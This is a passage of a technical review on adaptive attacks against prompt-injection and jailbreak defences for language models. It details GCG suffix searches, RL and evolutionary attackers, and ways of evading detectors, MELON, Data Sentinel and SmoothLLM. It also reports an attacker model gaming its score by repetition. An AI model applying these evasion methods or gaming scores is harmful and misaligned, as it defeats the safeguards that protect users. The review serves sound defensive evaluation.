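Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers can save the intermediate versions, called checkpoints. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) uses these checkpoints to guide GCG towards a suffix that works on the finished model.

1. GCG attacks the first selected checkpoint, which is close to the undefended model and therefore easy to break.
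2. The suffix that works there becomes the starting point for the next checkpoint.
3. The attack repeats this until it reaches the finished model.

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that breaks one should need only small changes to break the next. Attacking every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues select checkpoints where the training gradient is large, since the weights are changing most there.

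Each main result uses 50 AlpacaFarm cases. Checkpoint-GCG reached an attack success rate of up to 100 percent against StruQ and up to 96 percent against SecAlign across three models. Standard GCG succeeded in 6 percent of cases against SecAlign on Llama 3, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total improved this only marginally. Checkpoint-GCG's gain therefore comes mainly from its starting point, not from extra computation.

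| Test of Checkpoint-GCG | Cases | ASR | Bound, these cases | Bound, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, highest of three models | 50 | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign, highest of three models | 50 | 96% | 4% | 12% |
| SecAlign on Llama 3, varied injected instructions | 20 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| SecAlign on Llama 3, one suffix for all cases | 198 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 30% |

The bounds for similar cases again use 95 percent confidence. In the first two rows they are slightly too low, because each uses the model with the highest ASR of the three. An earlier version of the paper, *Alignment Under Pressure* (2025), had only ten cases per setting, so even ten successes would have given a bound of 26 percent for similar cases.

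The third row uses a different dataset, in which every case has its own injected instruction and target reply. Standard GCG with the same number of steps succeeded in 15 percent of those cases. For the last row, Yang and colleagues optimised one suffix on ten cases and tested it on 198 others. A standard GCG suffix failed on all 198.

Attackers don't normally have a developer's checkpoints, but the bound still holds because the checkpoints only help to find the suffix, which Yang and colleagues test on the finished model.

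The method also works without checkpoints if the original and defended weights are both public. Mixing the two sets in gradually changing proportions produced 51 artificial models to use as the stepping stones. This broke 18 of 20 cases against SecAlign on Llama 3, so the robust rate is at most 10 percent for those cases and 28 percent for similar ones. The method can also improve attacks other than GCG, and raised the ASR of BEAST from 0 to 80 percent.

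Standard GCG had a low ASR on SecAlign's Llama model largely because its search missed suffixes that would have worked. The training had made these suffixes harder to find, but many still existed.

### Do these bounds hold for injected text?

Pandya and colleagues describe no round-trip check. Their algorithm searches over token sequences and returns one. The main text of Yang and colleagues' paper and the account of GCG by Chen, Wang and colleagues don't describe a check either. Their programs may still include one, because common GCG code filters candidates by default. But on the documented evidence, all these figures bound robustness only against an attacker who can submit token IDs.

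Few prompt injection attackers can do that, since the victim's application tokenises whatever they plant. Downloading the model's weights doesn't change this, because the attacker still has no control over the input to the victim's copy.

ASTRA also has more places where tokens could merge. The suffix has a join at each end, and the tokens ASTRA adds before the instruction create two more, one with the original data and one with the instruction. If a delimiter that the tokeniser treats as a special token comes immediately after the data, no merge can cross the join at the end of the suffix. The other three joins lie inside the data, where neither the filter nor the delimiters prevent merges.

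Resubmitting the successful attacks as text, and passing them through the filter too, would supply the missing bounds with little extra work. Yang and colleagues used the same suffix on all 198 cases, always after the same instruction, so one round-trip check might answer most of the question for that suffix.

A new search could also enforce consistent tokenisation by drawing replacements only from tokens that pass the check. This would lose little effectiveness if random candidates work about as well as those chosen using the gradient.

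### How the defenders responded

The developers of StruQ and SecAlign gave Pandya and colleagues the models and feedback. In the DefensiveTokens paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation-based attacks generally require the model's weights, the prompt template, details of the defence and a lot of computing. These requirements affect how many attackers will succeed, but not the robust rate.

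These attacks can also work without access to the target model's weights. SecAlign's developers have since released an improved version, SecAlign++, which was used to defend Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama 3.1 model. Yang and colleagues optimised a suffix on the older SecAlign model, and it succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B in 63.9 percent of cases without using the new model's weights. After five more GCG steps with those weights, it succeeded in 78.3 percent of 198 cases.

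A standard GCG suffix from the same older model never worked on the new one, even after 5,000 further steps. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer either, so the risk seems to be greatest when an attacker can develop the suffix on a model closely related to the target.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers add the discovered suffixes to the training data. The experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that developers would then have to repeat the search on the retrained model before claiming an improvement.

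### JBShield and the choice of loss

Attacking JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal activations, requires a different loss. The detector gives each prompt a toxic score, which rises when the prompt looks harmful, and a jailbreak score, which rises when it looks like a known type of jailbreak. It blocks the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so an attacker only has to bring one score below its threshold.

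Derya and Sunar dropped the usual target sentence and tried several losses on Llama 3 8B, testing each on 100 harmful requests. One loss term acts on the model's refusal direction, an activation pattern linked to refusing. Other terms lower the detector's scores. They calculate ASR over only the requests for which the search produced a suffix, so the last column gives the number of successes out of all 100.

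| What the loss targets | Suffixes produced | Reported ASR | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Lowering the jailbreak score was easy, but the model then gave no harmful answers. Lowering the toxic score worked much better. Derya and Sunar chose the combination in the last row as their final attack, and it has the highest reported ASR. However, it succeeded on no more of the 100 requests than lowering the toxic score alone did.

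The conversion also changes the bound. The 46.6 percent quoted earlier covers only the 88 requests that yielded a suffix. For all 100 requests, the robust rate is at most 53 percent. For similar requests, it is at most 62 percent with 95 percent confidence. Derya and Sunar describe no round-trip check and did not release their code with the paper, so this bound applies to an attacker who can submit token IDs.

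JBShield sets its thresholds from example prompts, so the attack was also repeated after recalibrating the defence with 10 to 50 examples of each kind. The attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 requests. A second version of JBShield changes the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt. The final attack succeeded on 27 requests against that version, which puts an upper bound of 73 percent on its robustness.

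Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, RTV. For each prompt, it measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. It blocks the prompt if these 15 numbers fit neither the usual pattern for harmless requests nor the one for plainly harmful requests. An attacker therefore has to suppress refusal while keeping all 15 numbers close to normal.

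The attack on RTV was designed with full knowledge of how the defence works, and its loss included a term for evading it. The better of two versions succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. RTV's robust rate on the 100 requests is therefore at most 93 percent, but the low success rate could be due to either a strong detector or a weak search.

Another of their tests suggests that the search may be weak. RTV missed 21 of 50 prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes and revises a jailbreak in ordinary prose. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of those 21 prompts drew a harmful answer, so the miss rate isn't an ASR. But if many of them did, they would set a much tighter bound on RTV's robustness, and because PAIR's prompts are written as text, that bound would also hold for attackers who can only type.

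## Adaptive attacks that search in text

A text-level attack proposes strings and leaves tokenisation to the system under test. The system filters each string, inserts it into the template and encodes the result, and the attack scores the string by the model's reply. Any merges or deletions happen before scoring, so the search can't select tokens that the model never received. In the toy example, the attack would score "abc" as the single token 4, never as ab and c. Every input it scores is reachable, so the attack is tokenisation-consistent by construction and needs no round-trip check.

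Many of these attacks use a second language model to write the candidates. Its tokeniser doesn't need to match the target's, because the target receives only text.

### Errors that remain

An attack that searches in text is consistent by construction only with the system it queries, which may differ from the one that users reach. An evaluator's local copy may have the wrong template, another tokeniser version, rounded weights or different filter settings. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) deliberately switched off the safety classifiers and all other defences outside the model when they attacked Google's Gemini models. Their results bound the robustness of the models alone, and the complete products may be more robust.

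Judge errors also remain, and a search can make them worse because it favours whatever scores well. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges of jailbreaks with human reviewers. The ASR from a language model prompted for a yes-or-no verdict differed from the human one by 11.66 percentage points. The gap was 8.33 points for LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify harmful content, and 0.34 points for a panel of several cooperating judges. The judges tended to rely on superficial cues such as the word "sure", and they misjudged harmful content inside fiction. Prompt injection tests can often avoid such a judge by checking whether the system carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email.

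### The demand for adaptive evaluation

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and security researchers still assume that the attacker knows the system's design. Machine learning researchers adopted the same rule while studying image classifiers, which an attacker can mislead by altering a picture slightly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that some defences seemed robust only because they obscured the gradients that attacks relied on. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then explained how to design attacks for particular defences, and Derya and Sunar credit them with the methodology behind adaptive evaluation of language models.

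Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the largest test of this kind for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the field had forgotten the earlier lesson and was testing defences less well than image classification researchers had a decade before. Developers tested their defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a generic attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

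Algorithms that needed little compute broke the defences of image models far more effectively than any person could. Automated attacks on language models, however, are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people often do better. Nasr and colleagues therefore used both automated attacks and human attackers.

### One loop, four attacks

They describe all their attacks as the same loop:

1. **Propose.** Produce one or more candidate inputs.
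2. **Score.** Try the candidates on the defended model and measure how close they come to the goal.
3. **Select.** Keep the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** Use them to change the next candidates or the method that proposes them.

Nasr and colleagues used the gradient version, GCG as Zou and colleagues published it, against only one defence. In their appendix, they call gradient methods brittle because the search has to turn continuous embeddings back into discrete tokens, but they describe no check that those tokens stay the same after decoding and re-encoding. They generally recommend attacks that work directly in text because they consider gradient attacks still unreliable. Text attacks also have the advantage of consistent tokenisation, though their argument doesn't rely on this.

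The reinforcement-learning version trains a language model to attack. The attacker model, which has had no safety training, writes a candidate attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Each session's score is the best score from its five rounds. After 32 sessions on a test case, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make successful attacks more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

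For some defences, the score includes the probability that the target model assigns to a particular reply. Ordinary users of a hosted service usually can't see this probability, but the attack uses it only to guide the search.

The search version uses an evolutionary method and doesn't change the attacker's weights. A program stores earlier attempts in a grid by length and diversity, keeping only the best one in each cell. At each step, it shows Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of them, with their scores and the target's replies, asks for improvements, and samples eight new candidates. Another language model rates every attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare success or failure would give the search no way to measure progress. The search may query the target up to 800 times per case.

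For the human version, more than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They typed their attacks into a text box and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so contestants kept shortening attacks that already worked.

### Twelve defences

Three of the twelve defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to give it special attention. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker's text arrives in the tools' output. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 percent of cases, while the search succeeded in over 95 percent.

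The third, RPO, adds a system prompt that its developers optimised to resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98 percent against it, and GCG reached 96 percent. Since GCG's handling of tokens is undocumented here, its result bounds robustness only against attackers who can submit token IDs. The reinforcement-learning result also applies to attackers who submit text, and it sets a tighter upper bound of 2 percent on robustness.

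The next three defences rely on training. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a newer version of SecAlign, had an ASR of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search raised this to 96 percent.

These results set upper bounds on robustness to attacks that can be typed as text. Earlier attacks hadn't established these bounds, because the token-level attacks on StruQ and SecAlign had no documented round-trip check and the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers used inputs that nobody can type. For the cases and models in this test, the robust rate against typed attacks is 0 percent for StruQ and Circuit Breakers and at most 4 percent for Meta SecAlign. If the 80 scenarios were independent, Meta SecAlign's robust rate on similar cases would be at most about 9 percent with 95 percent confidence.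 The scenarios probably aren't fully independent, because each pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and either can occur in several pairs.

In the StruQ test, the attacker model also exploited the search's score by repeating a string many times. The repetition made the target more likely to echo the string, which earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

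Four more defences are detectors that screen text for attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. When the detectors guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 90 percent of cases against Protect AI, 94 percent against PromptGuard, 90 percent against Model Armor and 71 percent against PIGuard. The search had access to each detector's confidence score. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block much harmless text.

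The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags an attack if the model fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. A reinforcement learning attack evaded it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with more than 80 percent accuracy. That accuracy isn't an ASR, because a hijacked model can still get the attacker's task wrong.

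MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the untrusted text must have caused them. When the search used no knowledge of MELON, it succeeded in 76 percent of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. With full knowledge, it found instructions that applied only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

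### The same defences on different models

The headline figures hide large differences between models. The table gives ASRs on AgentDojo for the benchmark's fixed attack and for the search.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
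| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A developer who used that attack to test a new defence on this model would measure perfect robustness even if the defence did nothing.

The search was much less successful on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini. With Spotlighting, the ASR on GPT-5 Mini was 47 percent, so the robust rate is at most 53 percent, compared with at most 1 percent for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel runs per case, would also produce a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. They ran the search only once per case and note that results vary a lot between runs, so chance could explain some smaller oddities, such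 as the higher ASR with Protect AI than with no defence. That result could also be due to their leaving out some of the attacker's goals when testing Protect AI.

### Contestants and the search

The contestants and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, so their collective ASR was 100 percent. The search had an ASR of 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario.

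This compares many people with one run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. The collective figure still sets the bound, so the robust rate on these scenarios is zero. That rate may not hold for other tasks, since the contest tested each defence on only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

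Contestants won points only if the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's original task. The main results, like the automated tests, count an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's goal, whether or not it also completes the user's task. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants defeated every challenge, but their appendix lists 0.0 percent of submissions as successful against GPT-5 with Protect AI. The stricter rule for points or rounding could explain the difference.

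### Objections to the test

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, though no real attacker has it, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They leave the question of how much computation is needed to break it to later research. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break within 24 hours doesn't offer that protection.

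Their own data weaken the objection further. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110, for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians exclude the cases that the search failed to break, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A standard GCG run, by comparison, evaluates 256,000 candidates. The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, which requires training an attacker model.

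The definition of the robust rate should include an attack budget if the service limits how often an attacker can try. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attack on coding agents succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The upper bound on robustness therefore falls from about 95 percent with one attempt to 37 percent with a hundred.

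Nasr and colleagues also tested the twelve defences on different benchmarks and against different attacks, usually those from the original papers plus some additions. They warn that the results can't be used to rank the defences, but each bound still holds individually.

Another objection is that most attackers are less capable than this. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of a larger defence. To predict how many of next month's attacks will succeed, an operator needs data on the attacks people send, which a worst-case bound can't provide. But the detectors also reduce the number of ordinary tasks a model completes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a detector and 39 percent with PIGuard or Protect AI.

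The choice of defences limits the conclusion more than any of these objections do. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the selected scenarios, an attack on such a system must fail because the text arrives too late to change the plan. Nasr and colleagues note that this design suits only some tasks and makes agents less useful, and they suggest testing it on tasks where the plan has to depend on the text. The twelve results therefore provide little evidence about defences that restrict the agent's actions regardless of what the model reads.

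### Other adaptive tests

Later studies also find that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, though the gap is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues (2025) had earlier bypassed eight defences against prompt injection, with an ASR above 50 percent against each.

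Generic attacks, which are not designed for a particular defence, can set a much looser upper bound on its robustness. Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreak attacks against five defences on two open models and measured how much each defence reduced an attack's success rate. The best defence, Hidden State Guard, reads the model's internal activations and blocks suspicious prompts. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the success rate of 11 attacks by at least 96 percent.

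Hidden State Guard did badly against ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation. ActorBreaker succeeded in 76 percent of cases on the undefended model, and Hidden State Guard reduced this by only 32 percent, to about 52 percent. Its robust rate is therefore at most 48 percent, even though its average reduction over all 13 attacks was 88 percent. On Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, ActorBreaker succeeded in about 51 percent of cases, so the robust rate is at most 49 percent. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues lowered the bound for Circuit Breakers to zero, though possibly on another model.

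*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in lightweight filters, which stopped simple attacks but consistently let through long prompts full of reasoning.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Kurakin and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2025 study, ran the most detailed later test. Their attack replaces the single model that proposes candidates with 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per case.

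In each of the 100 scenarios, an agent uses tools and the attacker tries to trigger one unrelated, usually harmless action. Using harmless goals separates a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognise danger. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments, which leaves little room for judge errors.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that nobody broke, which is also the upper bound on robustness for the bare models.

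| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

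Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly robust against the weaker attacker, but a stronger attacker with the same number of queries broke 13 of the 100 scenarios, and more queries raised this to 34. This suggests that a low ASR can reflect a weak attacker, and that a bound may need updating whenever better attacker models appear. The targets also differ in robustness, since the same attack broke almost every scenario on the three open models.

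Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attack on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the 2025 study, this time against Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google offers it to customers, with the outside defences switched on. Their attack broke six scenarios within 25 queries, while Prompt Siren, the only adaptive attack they could find with public code, broke two. The robust rate of this complete system is therefore at most 92.5 percent. The outside defences may explain why so few attacks succeeded, but the attack also used fewer queries and a weaker attacker model, and it pursued harmful goals that the target might recognise.

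This is also not a repeat of the original experiment. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their adaptive attacks private to prevent misuse, which makes it hard to run old attacks on new models or defences. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI instead used its own automated attacker, mixing the attacker's prompt injections into the training of GPT-5.6, which made the model steadily more robust to prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues expect lasting gains only if developers keep optimising the attacks during training, so this approach is closer to their recommendation than training on a fixed set of attacks.

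### Defences that held

Some defences held in adaptive tests in 2026. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a language model tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from other models. Of the nine configurations tested, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used a filter in ordinary application code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

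That is strong evidence that the filter works against this particular attacker, but the 15,000 attacks targeted only a few secrets, so they aren't 15,000 independent tests. This kind of filter also suits secrets better than jailbreaks, because with a secret the developer knows in advance what the reply must not contain.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against explicit rules about what the agent may do. On AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced the average attack success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent over three runs. An adaptive attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded in only 2.6 percent of cases, so the fixed attacks set the tighter upper bound on robustness, 95.8 percent. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, tested on a weak model, with no search to improve it. Narisetty and colleagues call for a test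 with a stronger, optimised attack.

*MINE* (2026) presents a defence of the same name that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of the method. The attack places two passages on the document's topic at opposite ends of the document, which gives the attacker two chances to get past the filter. MINE kept the highest accuracy of all the defences compared. But the attack documents were prepared in advance and were not adjusted based on MINE's responses.

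*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method for agents, tested an attack that learns from the target. For most combinations of model and defence, no candidate earned a reward, so the search had nothing to improve on. The paper left these runs out of its robustness results rather than reporting an ASR near zero, because a search that fails to start does not show that a defence can withstand one that works.

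## When the defence or the attacker changes the tokenisation

Checking whether an attack's tokens match the model's is simple when every text has only one tokenisation. Some defences split the text at random, so the same message reaches the model as different tokens each time. Someone who runs an open model can also skip the tokeniser and submit any sequence of tokens.

### Skipping merges at random

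BPE-dropout is byte-pair encoding in which the tokeniser randomly skips some merges, so "studying" might be split into "study" and "ing". In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tried it as a defence against GCG. The idea was that a GCG suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens, so breaking them up might stop the suffix from working. Ordinary text should suffer less, because the model has already seen many oddly split words in training as a result of misspellings.

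Suppose the toy tokeniser skips each merge with 40 percent probability and doesn't retry it. The text "abc" then has three possible tokenisations.

| Tokens | Token IDs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0, 1, 2 | 40% |
| ab, c | 3, 2 | 24% |
| abc | 4 | 36% |

Typing "abc" can now produce either of the first two sequences, which the ordinary tokeniser never produces. A round-trip check based on that tokeniser would reject both, although the defended model receives one of them 64 percent of the time. The attacker still can't choose which of the three sequences the model receives.

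### Minimising the expected loss

Write $r$ for the defence's random choices and $E_r(t)$ for the full input in tokens, template included, that the model receives when the attacker types $t$. A consistent attack looks for the text with the lowest average loss over these choices:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(E_r(t))\big].$$

A long prompt has too many tokenisations to list, so the program estimates the average from $m$ random draws:

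$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(E_{r_j}(t)).$$

The draws must come from the same distribution that the defence uses at inference. If the defence always splits a text the same way, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

Suppose the suffix "abc" has a loss of 0.1 as a single token and 5 when split, while "cc", which has no merge to skip, always has a loss of 1. A search that uses the ordinary tokeniser selects "abc", although its expected loss is $0.36 \times 0.1 + 0.64 \times 5$, or about 3.2. A consistent search selects "cc". If the attack works whenever the loss is below 2, "cc" works every time, but an evaluator who optimised with the ordinary tokeniser would test "abc" and conclude that the defence stops 64 percent of attempts.

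Sampling means the search requires more compute. With ten draws per candidate, a standard GCG run takes 2.56 million evaluations instead of 256,000. The averages are also noisy, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. The lowest loss among 512 candidates will be partly due to luck, so the evaluator should score the final text on fresh draws.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee a high success rate either. Suppose one suffix gives the target reply a probability of 50 percent under every tokenisation, and another gives it 90 percent under four-fifths of them and 0.01 percent under the rest. The second produces the target more often, 72 percent of the time, but its average loss is 1.9 compared with 0.7 for the first, because the logarithm makes the loss very large where the probability is tiny. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this problem.

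GCG also has to combine gradients from splits of different lengths, the problem that arose with SmoothLLM. A text-level attack needs only a score for each string and can average that score over as many splits as the evaluator's compute allows.

### What the test of BPE-dropout found

*Baseline Defenses* used standard GCG suffixes optimised on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Guanaco. It tested them on both models and on Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. The tests skipped 20 to 80 percent of merges, and skipping 40 percent worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco.

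The adaptive attack limited the suffix to single characters separated by spaces. Like "cc" in the toy example, such a suffix leaves few merges for dropout to skip. However, the search ran without dropout, so it didn't minimise the expected loss. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), averaged over four runs for the random splits.

| Model | Merges skipped | No attack | Original suffix | Spaced characters |
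|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | none | 6% | 79% | 7% |
| Vicuna | 40% | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | none | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| Guanaco | 40% | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Falcon | none | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| Falcon | 40% | 73% | 78% | 81% |

On Vicuna, the spaced characters did hardly better than no attack even with the ordinary tokeniser. Because the search failed even without dropout, this result gives no information about the defence. On Guanaco, the spaced characters worked in 77 percent of cases without dropout and 50 percent with it. Dropout also splits the harmful request, which may explain the fall. A search that included dropout would have accounted for those splits.

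The tightest bounds for Vicuna and Guanaco therefore come from the original suffix, which nobody had adapted to the defence. With one try per request, the robust rate is at most 48 percent for both models. This bound applies to attackers who can submit only text, since the tokeniser can skip merges only when it starts from text. It also depends on a judge that looks for refusal phrases. An attacker who can resend the message gets a new split each time, so the bound for several tries could be much lower. Falcon's figures are of little use for judging the defence because Falcon complied with most harmful requests anyway.

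With dropout, Vicuna also complied with 11 percent of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6 percent. A manual check confirmed that the replies were coherent. The paper suggests that safety training had taught the models to refuse normally tokenised requests but not ones that dropout had broken up. Dropout also lowered win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, from 54 to 48 percent for Vicuna and from 53 to 49 percent for Guanaco.

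The same paper tested paraphrasing, which changes the tokens by rewriting the text. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt, the ASR on Vicuna fell from 79 to 5 percent, about the same as with no attack. An adaptive attacker would look for a prompt that the paraphraser turns into a working attack. With Llama-2 as the paraphraser and full access to its weights, GCG found an input that made Llama-2 return a chosen ten-token adversarial string exactly. This demonstration used only one string, so it provides no ASR, but it shows that paraphrasing doesn't necessarily remove an attack.

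### SmoothLLM and its adaptive test

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomises characters instead of merges. The defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt and alters $q$ percent of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace existing ones with random ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. A judge then labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the defence returns a random reply from the majority group.

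Compared with using a single altered copy, the vote can lower or raise the attack's success rate, depending on how likely each copy is to produce a harmful reply. With ten copies, the attack needs at least six harmful replies. If each copy independently has a 30 percent chance of producing one, the attack succeeds about 5 percent of the time. If the chance is 72 percent, the attack succeeds about 88 percent of the time.

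GCG suffixes optimised on the undefended model had an ASR of 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama-2 without a defence. SmoothLLM reduced both to below 1 percent when it used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt. PAIR's prose jailbreaks succeeded much more often against SmoothLLM. The next table compares the two attacks on another set of requests, with ten copies and 5 percent of characters altered.

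| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 1% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

On Vicuna, GCG's result sets an upper bound of 99 percent on the robust rate. PAIR's result lowers that bound to 53 percent, even when attackers can only type text.

Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of GCG. Because the altered copies differ in length, the search used the token-altering substitute described earlier. When transferred to the real defence, the resulting suffixes were no stronger than suffixes optimised on an undefended model.

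This is weak evidence for the defence, because the search averaged over the wrong inputs. In the toy example, changing one character can turn "abc" into "acc", which replaces the single token 4 with the three tokens 0, 2 and 2, whereas changing one token would replace 4 with one other token. The search and the defence therefore draw from different distributions, so the attack isn't consistent in the expected-loss sense.

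Robey and colleagues conclude that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively because the defence isn't differentiable. But a search that needs only scores, not gradients, could still attack the defence using its real character changes.

Their certificate assumes that a suffix fails only once $k$ of its characters have changed, which helps to explain why such a search should look for suffixes that survive many changes. The Llama-2 prompts in the test averaged 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix, so swapping 5 percent of the prompt changes eight characters per copy. If a suffix fails once two of its own characters have changed, about 99 percent of the copies are harmless and the vote blocks the attack. If it fails only after eight such changes, more than 99 percent of the copies still produce a harmful reply, and the vote almost always lets the attack through.

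Unlike running GCG on an undefended model, minimising the expected loss favours suffixes that tolerate changes. The adaptive test does not show whether a search could find suffixes tolerant enough to win the vote.

Altering more characters makes such suffixes harder to find, but it also damages the user's message. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters overwritten, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. At higher rates, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some judges count that reply as a jailbreak, so an ASR measured at those rates could be too high.

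### Later tests of random defences

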